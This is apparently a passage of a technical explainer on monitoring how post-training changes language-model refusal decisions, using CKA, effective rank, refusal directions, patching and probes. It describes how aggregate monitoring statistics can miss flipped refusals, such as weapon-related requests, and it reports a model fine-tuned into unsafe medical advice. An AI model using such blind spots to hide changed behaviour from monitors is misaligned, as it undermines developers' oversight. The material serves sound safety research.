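wᵀΣw = Σᵢ λᵢ (w·eᵢ)²

where eᵢ is the i-th principal direction. Effective rank uses the eigenvalues λᵢ but not the factors (w·eᵢ)², which determine how much each direction contributes to the margin. Average cosine depends on the angles between hidden states and CKA depends on their dot products, so neither involves w.

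These premises are not quite enough, because a statistic that doesn't depend on w could still constrain the decision. For example, if every hidden state and all the later weights stay the same, no margin can change, whatever w is. But effective rank, anisotropy and CKA can all keep the same value while the hidden states move. To complete the argument, we still need to show that such a movement can change the decision.

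### An example with four directions

Suppose a layer's hidden states vary along four uncorrelated directions with a mean of zero and variances of 10, 10, 10 and 0.1. The model chooses between two outputs based on the sign of the fourth coordinate.

| Change to the hidden states | Effective rank | Participation ratio | CKA with the original | Effect on decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.06 | 3.02 | 1 | – |
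| Delete the fourth coordinate | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0.99998 | All lost |
| Reverse the sign of the fourth coordinate | 3.06 | 3.02 | 1 | All reversed |
| Shrink the variance of the second and third to 0.1 | 1.18 | 1.06 | 0.59 | None |

Deleting the fourth coordinate reduces the margin to zero for every text but barely changes the statistics. Reversing its sign flips every decision and leaves the statistics unchanged. Shrinking the second and third directions looks like a severe collapse in the statistics, but every decision stays the same because the fourth coordinate is unchanged. If the hidden states lie symmetrically around the origin, the average cosine is close to zero in all four rows.

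A variance as small as 0.1 can produce a firm decision if the output weights amplify it. With a weight of 10 on the fourth coordinate, the margin has a standard deviation of 3.2, and a margin of that size means odds of about 24 to 1.

A stage could also change only the output weight, from 10 to −10. This would reverse every decision but leave the hidden states identical, so every statistic computed from the hidden states would stay the same.

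*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2026) shows analytically that in two-layer linear networks, representation and function can each change without the other. Changing only the representation is easy. If two hidden coordinates each have a variance of 1, multiplying the first by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 leaves the output unchanged, but effective rank falls from 2 to 1.06 and CKA between the two versions is 0.71.

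Braun and colleagues also find that networks robust to noise in their weights have much less of this freedom. In the example above, a random error in the first outgoing weight affects the output ten times as much after the stretch, so a network that must tolerate such errors could not stretch the coordinate this far. If ordinary training tends to produce robust networks, geometry and function may be more closely linked in practice than the algebra requires.

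### Averaging over texts and tokens

An average over a whole corpus can also hide a change that affects only a few inputs. The reference corpus of Liu and colleagues has 12,000 texts. If the fourth coordinate in the example reverses on only 120 typical texts, or 1 per cent of the corpus, CKA falls by about one part in a million and effective rank is still 3.06. But those 120 texts could include all of the corpus's requests for help with a particular kind of weapon.

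Averages of behaviour have the same weakness, since the 120 changed decisions would move an accuracy score over all 12,000 texts by at most one percentage point. Measuring the relevant texts separately helps in both cases. About 2,000 texts in this corpus concern refusals, and the 120 make up 6 per cent of those. However, a geometric statistic computed on those 2,000 texts alone would still not account for the direction that separates refusing from complying.

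Computing the statistic over every token in a text makes the problem worse. Suppose each text has 300 tokens and the choice between refusing and complying depends mainly on the hidden state at the end of the prompt. The 120 hidden states that matter are then among 3.6 million.

Real models provide some evidence of this effect. In *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models on helpful responses, harmless responses or a mixture of both, and compared the hidden states at the last token of each prompt. The three kinds of training left different patterns in these states, but the differences became much weaker when the researchers pooled the last 16 tokens instead.

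Averaging mainly hides rare changes of ordinary size, but very large ones can still show up. As the earlier example with shifted tokens showed, moving 1 per cent of the hidden states by a very large vector can lower CKA to about 0.1.

### Do real models rely on small directions?

The four-direction example shows that a corpus-wide statistic can miss a changed decision, but real models may not behave this way. If their decisions depended mostly on the directions with the most variance, a changed decision would usually come with a visible change in effective rank or CKA. The BERT deletion test described earlier is one reason to doubt that decisions depend mostly on those directions, and researchers have since tested larger models.

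Li and colleagues tested the deletions on six models using SciQ, the set of science questions mentioned earlier. Each question has four options, so guessing gives an accuracy of about 0.25. Results for three of the models are typical.

| Model | Unmodified | Top 10 directions removed | Only top 10 kept | Top 50 removed | Only top 50 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.838 | 0.849 | 0.225 | 0.835 | 0.318 |
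| Pythia-6.9B | 0.896 | 0.893 | 0.202 | 0.906 | 0.327 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.970 | 0.966 | 0.155 | 0.970 | 0.308 |

In all six models, removing the top 10 or top 50 directions changed accuracy by at most 1.1 percentage points. With only the top 10 left, every model scored below chance.

Removing the top directions is more informative than keeping only the top 10. Keeping only 10 of more than 2,000 directions might ruin a model regardless of which 10 are kept, and a control with random directions would show whether it does. But if removing the top 50 barely reduces accuracy, a statistic that depends mostly on those directions is a poor measure of how well the model answers these questions. The experiment doesn't show that any single small direction is essential, because the model may spread each answer over hundreds of them.

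*Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* and *Variance Is Not Importance* report similar results for the older model GPT-2. According to *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026), the final layer of GPT-2 small has a participation ratio of only 1.4. Projecting its hidden states onto 32 principal directions, which keep about 99 per cent of the variance, raised perplexity from 29.3 to 269. In another test, adding vectors to the hidden states along eight random directions moved the output by 0.56 on the paper's scale, while adding them along the eight directions with the most variance moved it by only 0.12.

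*Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) kept just eight directions after an early block of GPT-2. These held about 95 per cent of the variance, but perplexity rose to 3,441. The paper proposes a formula:

importance = variance × sensitivity

Sensitivity is how much the output changes with a push of fixed size along a direction. The formula fits the four-direction example, where the three large directions have zero sensitivity and so have no importance for the decision.

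The paper's use of the formula is less convincing. It reports that sensitivity is roughly the same for all 768 dimensions and concludes that importance is spread broadly. But if sensitivity were uniform, importance would be proportional to variance, and two directions would account for about 90 per cent of both. Uniform sensitivity therefore cannot explain the deletion result, although the result itself still stands.

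The final normalization, which a model applies just before it computes its scores, may be part of the explanation. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that the direction with the most variance in Pythia-160M held over 90 per cent of the total in layers 3 to 7 and 64 per cent in the last layer, but only 6 per cent after the final normalization. Normalization makes all the vectors similar in length, so a few very long ones can no longer create a dominant direction. Much of the variance that dominates effective rank in the middle layers may therefore never reach the output in that form.

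Large directions can still matter for some decisions. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) removed individual principal components from selected layers of LLaMA-7B-Chat. The largest component mostly determined the format of the response, and the next two helped the model draw conclusions from its reasoning. Removing any of the others in the top ten had very little effect. If a post-training stage changed the response format in this model, the change would be more likely to show up in effective rank and CKA.

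### Directions that affect the prediction

Variance is a poor guide to importance, so it is natural to look for the important directions by how strongly they affect the output. Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers*, do this with a matrix that takes the place of the covariance matrix:

K = JᵀFJ, where F = diag(p) − ppᵀ

Here p is the list of next-token probabilities, and J contains the derivatives of the token scores with respect to the hidden states at one layer. A small change δ in the hidden states shifts the predictions by about ½ δᵀKδ, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new probabilities.

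With only two possible outputs, of probability p and 1 − p, this shift simplifies to

½ p(1 − p)(w·δ)²

The formula includes the direction w, which effective rank, anisotropy and CKA leave out. It also depends on how close the two outputs are in probability. Changing the margin by 0.1 produces a shift of 0.00125 when the outputs are equally likely, but only 0.00005 when one has a probability of 99 per cent. In the four-direction example, K's only non-zero eigenvalue belongs to the direction with the least variance.

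Mudarisov and colleagues used the leading eigenvectors of K to separate the directions that affect the prediction from those that hardly do. They moved hidden states equal distances along directions in each group. At almost every layer, moving along the sensitive directions changed the predictions by orders of magnitude more than moving along the others, and the gap usually widened towards the output. The number of sensitive directions, measured by the participation ratio of K, was far below the dimension of the hidden state.

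The groups were bound to differ to some extent, because they were chosen using K, which measures sensitivity. The informative results are the size of the difference and the small number of sensitive directions. If most directions hardly affect a prediction, hidden states can change a lot without altering it.

However, this result covers only small movements around hidden states from which the model already predicts well. The sensitive directions also depend on the text, so a direction that has no effect on one prediction may be crucial to another. K also predicts changes in the output better than changes in the loss. When Mudarisov and colleagues measured loss against the correct next token, a simple linear term predicted most of the change and K added little.

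### Components that change and components that matter

Researchers also use geometric statistics to locate the effects of training, assuming that the layers that changed most are responsible for the new behaviour. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*. They fully fine-tuned four models, with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, on six datasets covering sentiment classification, question answering and translation.

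They measured change with CKA and by comparing each layer's attention patterns before and after training. To measure importance, they used edge attribution patching, which scores the connections between a model's components. The method needs a normal input and a corrupted copy, such as a film review with the word "tedious" masked. For each connection, it estimates how much the margin between the right answer and the best wrong one would change if the connection carried the signal from the corrupted copy.

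The layers whose attention patterns changed most were often not those with the most important connections. The important connections were concentrated in a few layers, while changes in attention were spread more evenly. CKA fell most in roughly the last tenth of the layers, to between 0.7 and 0.9. Li, Sen and colleagues conclude that the size of an internal change is only weakly correlated with its causal relevance.

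The attribution scores are estimates, so they were checked by replacing signals directly. Replacing the signals on the 400 highest-scoring connections lowered performance by 79 to 86 per cent, compared with 44 to 67 per cent for 400 random connections. The method finds connections that matter more than average, but the large effect of random replacements suggests that the rest of the network matters too.

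A bigger gap in the argument is that the study measures how important a component is to the fine-tuned model, not how important the change in that component was. A component that already worked well in the base model may be essential without having changed. The results therefore show that the amount of change is a poor guide to which parts the model uses. To find out which changes produced the new behaviour, one would have to undo them one at a time and see whether the behaviour disappears.

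They did intervene directly in one experiment. Fine-tuning on one task usually hurt performance on a different kind of task, so they froze the components that mattered to both tasks. This improved performance on the other task in all nine cases they report, by 2 to 84 per cent compared with ordinary fine-tuning. Freezing the same number of other components would show how much of the gain came from training fewer weights.

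A change can be highly reproducible without causing a behaviour. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) gives a model report in which CKA between a base model and its fine-tuned version is lowest at the third-to-last layer. The pattern across layers hardly varied with paraphrased prompts or different training seeds, with correlations of 0.99. The report still labels the finding correlational and the layer only a candidate for further tests.

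### Reorganization without more refusals

In an experiment by Malhotra and colleagues, hidden states changed while a particular decision stayed much the same. They used LoRA to fine-tune three base models (TinyLlama-1.1B, Gemma-3-1B and Mistral-7B) and one instruction-tuned model, Phi-3-mini. They tracked the hidden states with persistent homology, which joins points within a steadily growing distance of each other and records when clusters merge and when loops appear or close.

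In all four models, the arrangement of the hidden states changed most early in training. Simpler measures, including total variance and the movement of the mean, also changed sharply early on. Yet the three base models refused only about 2 to 3 per cent of harmful prompts throughout, a rate that Malhotra and colleagues regard as the noise floor. In the fourth model, Phi-3-mini, refusals rose to between 8 and 40 per cent, depending on the training data.

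The base models' next-token probabilities did change, and they changed fastest at about the same time as the hidden states did. The refusal rate hardly moved, but it was measured on only 60 prompts, so a rate of 2 to 3 per cent means one or two refusals. One refusal in 60 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9 per cent, so the test could have missed a modest increase.

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) trained language models to have low CKA with one another. Their hidden states reached low CKA, but their predictions remained very similar. Like Davari and colleagues' alterations, this shows that CKA can change while outputs stay similar, but not that this happens in ordinary training.

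### When a statistic may still be useful

An imperfect statistic can still correlate with behaviour. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) gives a general reason to expect this. The geometry of a representation affects what a decoder can extract from it, and decoding accuracy is at least a rough proxy for function.

For CKA, the connection has an exact form. Take the centred hidden states of two checkpoints, X and Y, and give the n tokens a list of random labels, z, with independent entries of mean 0 and variance 1. A very simple classifier adds up the hidden states, each multiplied by its label, to get the direction Xᵀz. Its scores for the tokens are XXᵀz, and the same method applied to the later checkpoint gives YYᵀz. Averaged over all random labels, the dot product of the two lists of scores is

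Σᵢⱼ (XXᵀ)ᵢⱼ (YYᵀ)ᵢⱼ

which is the numerator of CKA. The denominator is the product of the two lists' typical lengths. CKA therefore measures how well the two checkpoints agree on average over every possible way of labelling the tokens. A high value means that most such classifiers would give similar scores, at least along the directions with a lot of variance. Refusing or complying is only one of those labellings, and it may be one on which the checkpoints disagree completely.

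*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses a stricter definition of representational similarity, based on how well one can reconstruct the whole input. Similarity in this sense guarantees similarity on every task whose answer the input determines. But the guarantee covers the information available in the hidden states, not how the model uses it. Reversing the fourth coordinate in the earlier example loses no information, yet it reverses every decision.

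Whether a statistic tracks behaviour therefore has to be tested in each setting. Usama and Chang found a correlation between CKA and variation in wording, which is good evidence for system prompts. That finding doesn't automatically carry over to other statistics, even in the same experiment, where CKA had almost no correlation (0.03) with the cosine similarity between the same hidden states treated as long vectors.

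To justify using effective rank or CKA to monitor refusals during SFT, a researcher would need to measure the statistic and the refusal rate on many SFT checkpoints, and find a relation between them that also holds on held-out checkpoints. Such a relation is most likely when training changes many behaviours at once, because a change in refusals then comes with broad changes in the hidden states, and least likely in a short stage that changes only one behaviour.

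## Measuring one decision directly

Effective rank, anisotropy and CKA do not identify the direction that a particular choice depends on. To measure that direction, an analyst first names the choice, writes pairs of prompts that differ in it, and records the decision margin at each checkpoint. The analyst then finds the direction or subspace that separates the pairs, measures how far the hidden states have moved along it, and intervenes to test whether that movement changes the output.

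### The choice and its margin

The choice has to be between outputs whose probabilities one can compute. Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, studied refusal in this way. Their prompts present a request and tell the model to begin its answer with REFUSE or COMPLY. The margin is

m = log P(REFUSE) − log P(COMPLY)

If each label is a single token, this equals the difference between the two tokens' scores, the w·h of the previous section, because the normalizing sum is the same for both tokens and cancels. The log-probability of a longer label is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities.

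A margin can change before any answer does. If it falls from 4 to 1, the probability of refusing, as a share of the two options, drops from 98 to 73 per cent, but a model that always picks the more likely label still refuses. Measuring margins can also take fewer prompts than counting refusals. Detecting a fall in the refusal rate from 95 to 90 per cent, with 80 per cent power at the 5 per cent significance level, takes about 430 prompts per checkpoint. If the change in margin averages 0.5 across prompts, with a standard deviation of 2, about 125 prompts are enough.

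The margin can be misleading because it ignores every other output. If REFUSE has a probability of 0.0002 and COMPLY 0.0001, the margin is 0.69, but the model almost always begins with something else. Post-training often changes how a model opens its answers, so it makes sense to record the total probability of the two options as well.

### What the pairs hold fixed

The two prompts in a pair should differ only in the thing under study. Sharma and colleagues used the language models GPT-4 and Gemini to generate 100 requests in each of five categories, such as copyright and deception, and put each request into two prompts. One tells the model to be as helpful as possible and comply, and the other tells it to follow safety policies strictly. Both contain the same request, so its topic and wording cancel out. The margin comes from a third, neutral prompt with the same request.

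*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) instead used 256 pairs of one harmful and one harmless prompt. The two designs can find different directions. Pairs with different instructions may pick out how the model represents being told to be strict, while pairs with different requests may pick out how it recognizes harm. Neither direction necessarily determines whether the model refuses. The paper cites earlier work which found that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately.

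### From a shift to a change in the margin

In the last layer, the relevant direction is exactly w, the difference between the two tokens' rows in the output matrix. Suppose w has length 4 and a post-training stage moves the hidden state by a vector of length 10, of which only 0.5 lies along w. The margin changes by 0.5 × 4 = 2, which multiplies the odds between the two outputs by exp(2), or about 7.4. If the same shift were perpendicular to w, the margin would not change.

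The component that matters for the decision accounts for only 0.25 per cent of the shift's squared length, so we can learn very little about the decision from the size of the shift.

A stage can also change the output matrix. If h and w become h′ and w′, then

m′ − m = w·(h′ − h) + (w′ − w)·h′

The first term is the effect of the change in the hidden state, and the second is the effect of the change in the output weights. The second term is zero if the stage doesn't change the output matrix.

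This calculation is exact only for hidden states measured after the final normalization. Many models use a version that divides the hidden state x by its root-mean-square value and multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor. With those factors absorbed into w, the margin is

m = √d (w·x) / ‖x‖

so a shift at right angles to w can still change the margin by changing the length of x. Suppose x has length 20 and nearly all of it is at right angles to w. A shift of length 10 that points against this part of x roughly halves its length and so roughly doubles the margin, say from 1 to 2. It cannot reverse the choice, because w·x keeps its sign. If x had length 1,000, the same shift could change the margin by only about 1 per cent.

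### Directions and subspaces

In earlier layers there is no such vector to read off, so researchers estimate a direction from the pairs. The simplest estimate is the difference in means:

r = mean of h over one side of the pairs − mean of h over the other

Nguyen and colleagues divide r by the average length of the hidden states at each layer, because hidden states tend to get longer in later layers, which would otherwise make directions there look stronger.

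Different requests may separate along different directions, so Sharma and colleagues use subspaces instead of a single direction. They subtract one hidden state from the other in each pair, centre the differences and find their principal components. The two components whose scores correlate most strongly with the margin form the decision subspace. They then remove this subspace from the differences and use the top two components of what remains as the subspace for one category of request.

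The centring step subtracts the average of the pair differences, which is the difference in means. Suppose two pairs have differences of (3, 1) and (3, −1). Both separate mainly along the first axis, and the difference in means is (3, 0). After centring, the differences are (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the principal component is the second axis. The method finds how the separation varies between requests and can leave out what all the requests share. It would be safer to keep the difference in means as one direction of the subspace and add principal components to it.

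To compare two subspaces of dimension k, Sharma and colleagues use

overlap = ‖BᵀB′‖² / k

where the columns of B and B′ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning each subspace. The overlap is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. Between categories of refusal, it averaged 0.67 in Llama-3-8B, 0.27 in Gemma-2-9B and 0.33 in Mistral-7B, compared with about 0.0005 for random subspaces. Different kinds of refusal therefore share some structure even after the decision subspace has gone.

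### Refusal directions after three kinds of training

Directions can move between checkpoints, which complicates any measurement along them. Nguyen and colleagues used three methods to train three base models (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B) to refuse harmful requests: ordinary SFT, SFT on answers that begin with reasoning about whether the request is safe, and ORPO, a preference method that, unlike DPO, needs no frozen reference model. They computed the difference-in-means direction at every layer of every model.

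In all three architectures, SFT, ORPO and reasoning training each moved the refusal direction away from the base model's, and the three resulting directions also diverged from one another. The SFT and ORPO directions stayed closer to each other than to the reasoning direction. In Gemma, all three partly converged again in layers 13 to 21, and the cosine between the SFT and ORPO directions then fell only from 0.8 to 0.72 in the late layers. In Qwen, only the SFT and ORPO directions converged again. The directions converged least in Llama.

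In Llama and Qwen, the length of the normalized direction peaked between layers 22 and 30 after SFT and ORPO, but rose gradually through the network after reasoning-based training. Nguyen and colleagues interpret the gradual rise as a more distributed representation of refusal. Timing is another possible explanation. A model that reasons before it answers may not have decided to refuse by the end of the prompt, so a direction measured there could be weak.

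The old direction can understate a change between checkpoints. If the cosine between the old and new directions is 0.6, a movement of 5 along the new one appears as a movement of only 3 along the old one. Re-estimating the direction at each checkpoint avoids this, but then each checkpoint is measured along a different direction. Reporting the movement along both directions, together with their cosine, helps separate movement from the change in direction.

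Sampling error can also lower the cosine below 1. If r has length 1 and the pair differences have a total variance of 64, the average over 256 pairs has an error with a squared length of about 64/256 = 0.25. Two estimates from separate sets of 256 pairs would then have a cosine of about 1/1.25 = 0.8, even in the same checkpoint. Nguyen and colleagues used the same prompts for every model, so the errors are partly shared and should matter less. Splitting the prompts in half and comparing the two estimates within one checkpoint would show how much they matter.

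Two further details limit the comparison of training methods. ORPO requires pairs of answers, so its training set had 11,179 prompts while the other methods had 20,000, and some of the difference between methods may come from the data. The classification of answers was also unstable, as 18 of the 256 harmless prompts (7 per cent) changed from refusal to compliance between two runs of the same Gemma checkpoint with matched settings.

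### States just before an answer

The analyst also has to decide which token to measure. *When Correct Decisions Hide Internal Stress* (Zhao, Han and Hovy, 2026) has the model choose between two captions for an image, labelled A and B. It takes the hidden state from the position immediately before the answer, when the model has read both options but has not yet written anything.

Zhao, Han and Hovy tested five vision-language models on 11,522 false captions. They showed each pair of captions in both orders and kept only the cases where the model chose the true caption both times, which excludes cases where it merely prefers answer A. This left 79 to 85 per cent of the total. They then measured the distance between the hidden state and a reference state for the true caption as one minus their cosine similarity. To account for ordinary differences in wording, they subtracted the distance produced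 by a reworded caption that is also true.

The remaining distance was positive in all five models, ranging from 0.0093 in Gemma3-4B to 0.1293 in Qwen3VL-8B. The paper calls this a sign of internal stress behind a correct answer, but emphasizes that it does not show that the model will fail at other tasks.

A less worrying interpretation is that the model has simply understood the captions. A false caption gives clear grounds for choosing the other one, but a true rewording does not, so the state just before the answer should differ. Adjusting for the margin to account for this reduced the excess in InternVL3-2B from 0.038 to 0.011. The analysis was also repeated on the half of the cases with the most similar margins, but in Qwen3VL-4B those margins still differed by up to 8.75, a factor of about 6,300 in the odds.

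The sizes are also hard to compare between models, because a large shared mean pushes all cosines towards 1 and shrinks the distances. Gemma3-4B had the smallest excess in absolute terms but the largest relative to its spread between cases.

The design is more useful than the distance itself for comparing checkpoints. One could take the cases that both checkpoints answer correctly in both orders and compare the checkpoints' margins and positions along w. A smaller margin in the later checkpoint would show that it is closer to changing its answer, which a cosine between whole hidden states cannot show.

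### Intervening

So far, the measurements show only that a direction goes along with a choice. To test whether it affects the choice, one changes the hidden state and reruns the rest of the model. Sharma and colleagues remove the part that lies in a subspace:

h_new = h − BBᵀh

They did this on held-out prompts and recorded the average size of the change in the margin, both for the category that supplied the subspace and for the other four.

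| Model | Same category | Other categories | Random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 4.06 | 3.71 | 0.013 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5.03 | 4.73 | 0.025 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.11 | 2.99 | 0.021 |

A change of 4 in the margin multiplies or divides the odds by 55, so the subspaces clearly affect this decision. But removing the subspace for one category of request moved the margin nearly as much for the others, so the subspaces are not specific to a category. One reason is that Sharma and colleagues left the shared decision component in the subspaces when they intervened, although they had removed it before measuring overlap. This may also be why overlap predicted the effects on other categories poorly, with correlations of 0.43, 0.16 and 0.21 in the three models.

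The ratios, which range from 147 to 319, make the comparison with random subspaces look stronger than it is. A random two-dimensional subspace of a 4,096-dimensional space contains on average 0.05 per cent of a hidden state's squared length, so removing it hardly changes anything. The learned subspaces follow directions along which the hidden states vary a lot, so they probably contain far more of the squared length. A fairer control would remove the same amount of squared length along directions unrelated to refusal.

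Removing a component can also push the hidden state outside its normal range. Suppose the component along a direction is about 21 when the model refuses and 19 when it complies. Setting it to 0 changes it by about 20, ten times the difference between the two cases, so any effect on the model's output may have little to do with refusal. Replacing the component with its average of 20 would change it by only about 1.

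The case for two dimensions over one rests mainly on a test in a single layer of Gemma-2-9B.

| Dimensions removed | Same category | Other categories | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 3.8 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 5.1 | 0.82 |

Using two dimensions instead of one doubled the effect on the intended category but tripled the effect on the others. Sharma and colleagues chose two as a compromise. For testing whether a post-training stage changed one particular kind of refusal, the single direction is weaker but more specific.

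Researchers can directly test what changed between two checkpoints by copying hidden states from one into the other, which is called activation patching. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* does this in a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters, fine-tuned on incorrect medical advice. The original model recommended urgent care in 29 per cent of 93 emergencies, and the fine-tuned one did so significantly less often. CKA singled out the third-to-last layer but could not show that this layer caused the bad advice.

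Copying the original model's hidden states into the fine-tuned model at that layer raised the rate of urgent-care recommendations by 11.8 percentage points (95 per cent interval 2.2 to 20.4). Copying in the opposite direction lowered the original model's rate by 18.3 points. The same operation at the third layer had no significant effect, and neither did patching a control model fine-tuned on correct advice.

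This is good evidence that the altered hidden states cause the altered advice, but weaker evidence that the third-to-last layer is special. The hidden state there contains the results of every layer below it, so replacing it undoes the effects of fine-tuning in all of those layers. Patching at the third layer undoes only the effects in the first few. The comparison shows that important changes happen somewhere between the two layers, and finding out where would require patching the layers in between.

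### What a probe can read

Another way to find a direction is to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a label from the hidden states. High accuracy shows that the hidden states contain information about the label, but not that the model uses that information. In the earlier example with four directions, a probe could recover the first coordinate perfectly even though the model's choice depended only on the fourth.

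Billa (2026) reports many cases of this kind in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*. Billa trained small transformers, with 405,000 to 151 million parameters, on eight tasks such as copying digits, sorting and multiplication. At many checkpoints, he trained a probe to predict the answer's next correct token from the last layer's hidden states. Just before the smallest model learned to copy five digits, it got no answers right, but the probe predicted 81 per cent of the tokens. For reversing digits in an 85-million-parameter model, the figures were 0 and 77 per cent.

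Part of the gap comes from scoring the model on whole answers but the probe on individual tokens. If errors were independent, a probe with 81 per cent accuracy per token would get five tokens in a row right only 35 per cent of the time, which is still far above zero. For multiplication, though, the smallest model scored 44 per cent and the probe 76 per cent, and the same calculation for three tokens at 76 per cent also gives 44 per cent. The apparent hidden knowledge of multiplication could therefore be entirely an effect of the scoring.

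A probe can also score well by learning the task itself. Billa found high probe accuracy on comparing two numbers even in models with random weights. The task has so few possible answers that the probe could learn the mapping from the structure of the input. Training the same probe on a randomly initialized model shows how much of the probe's accuracy comes from its own learning.

Such errors could easily occur when comparing post-training stages. A probe may separate harmful from harmless requests with 99 per cent accuracy before and after a stage, even though the model has stopped refusing because a later layer no longer uses that information. A probe trained on the earlier checkpoint may also fail on the later one while the model still refuses, merely because the direction that separates the requests has rotated. Distinguishing these cases requires retraining the probe and then intervening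 along its direction.

### Dependence on the prompts

The estimated directions also depend on which prompts the analyst used. Sharma and colleagues resampled their training prompts, refitted the subspaces, and reported an average overlap of 0.69 in Llama-3-8B, 0.40 in Gemma-2-9B and 0.33 in Mistral-7B, on a scale where identical subspaces score 1. They call the subspaces highly reproducible because these values are hundreds of times what chance would give. But if the figures compare refits for the same category, as the description suggests, then a new sample of prompts changed Mistral's subspaces about as much as switching to a different category did.

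Chance overlap is too low a standard here because, in a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any two directions estimated from English requests will overlap far more than random ones. A better check is to estimate the direction from one set of prompts and test whether it predicts margins and responds to interventions on a set that someone else wrote. Including different wordings, languages and conversation lengths would help, because post-training may change a decision in only some of them.

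### Decisions nobody chose to measure

A decision-specific analysis covers only the decisions the analyst chose to test, but a post-training stage can also affect decisions unrelated to its subject. In *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on code with DPO, then asked it to choose between pairs of ordinary words in short texts unrelated to code. In one case, the original model slightly preferred "tie" to "jacket", while the code-trained model chose "jacket".

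They selected prompts on which the original model gave each of the two words between 48 and 52 per cent of their combined probability. The margin is at most 0.08 in either direction, so a very small change can reverse the choice. They explain the method with a first-order approximation. If training changes the weights by δ, the margin on a prompt changes by about g·δ, where g is the gradient of the margin with respect to the weights. Each choice therefore gives a little information about δ.

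To test whether the choices reflected the coding stage specifically, they trained a fresh copy of the original model on 5,664 of these one-word answers. It scored 51.2 per cent on HumanEval+, a set of programming problems. A control copy, trained on the same prompts with the answers shuffled among them, scored 45.9 per cent. The difference was 5.3 points, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.2 to 9.6. They repeated the experiment five times with new prompts and newly trained coding models. The difference was positive each time and averaged 4.8 points.

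The coding stage systematically changed many unrelated word choices, which an analyst who measured only refusals before and after the stage would have missed. However, the experiment selected near-ties because they are easy to change, so it does not show that training on code reverses firm decisions about unrelated matters. The changes, such as choosing "jacket" over "tie", were also harmless. The finding is a reason to look for side effects outside the target domain, but it does not show that they are usually serious.

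Near-ties could also be useful for monitoring, because a very small change in the model can flip its choice. Recording the full margin on a fixed set of prompts where the base model is almost undecided would show the size of the change as well as its direction.

### Screening, explaining and testing

Aggregate measures and decision-specific analyses have complementary weaknesses, so it makes sense to use both and to let behaviour settle the matter.

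| Method | What it is good for | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank, anisotropy, CKA | Finding large changes nobody expected | Changes along small directions, in a few texts or in the output weights |
| Margins, directions and interventions | Finding out what a change does to a named choice | Every choice not on the list |
| Behavioural tests | Establishing what the model does | Rare failures, and margins that have shrunk without changing an answer |

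Aggregate measures take little compute because one pass over the reference corpus gives all of them, and nobody has to decide in advance what might go wrong. Computing them separately for each kind of text and comparing them with repeated runs of the same stage shows where a change is unusually large. The analyst can then find the texts whose hidden states moved most, read the model's answers to them, and turn whatever looks different into a choice whose margin can be measured. In the medical example, CKA indicated where to look, patching showed that the change in the hidden states affected the model's answers, and the rate of urgent-care recommendations showed how the advice to users changed.

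Even if the screen finds no problem, developers should carry out the later steps and measure the margins of the decisions they care about most at every checkpoint. None of these measurements shows whether the model has become slower to learn. Testing that still requires a matched training run.

An unusual reading is not always a warning either. Billa found that effective rank, computed on one task's own texts, always reached its lowest point before a small model learned a hard task, and he describes it as a reliable precursor. But it reached that point within roughly the first 1,000 steps on every task, easy or hard, and the hard tasks took thousands of steps to learn, so the low point would have come first even if it were unrelated to learning.

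Behavioural tests should let the model answer freely, since a forced choice between two labels may not match what it does in conversation. They should also cover more than one aspect of the behaviour. In the medical experiment, patching raised the answers' safety rating, as judged by a language model, from 1.97 to 3.73 out of 5, slightly above the original model's 3.57, but recommendations of urgent care had only partly recovered in the same analysis. If the margins and the free answers disagree, the free answers show what the model does, and the analyst needs better prompts or a better definition of the choice.
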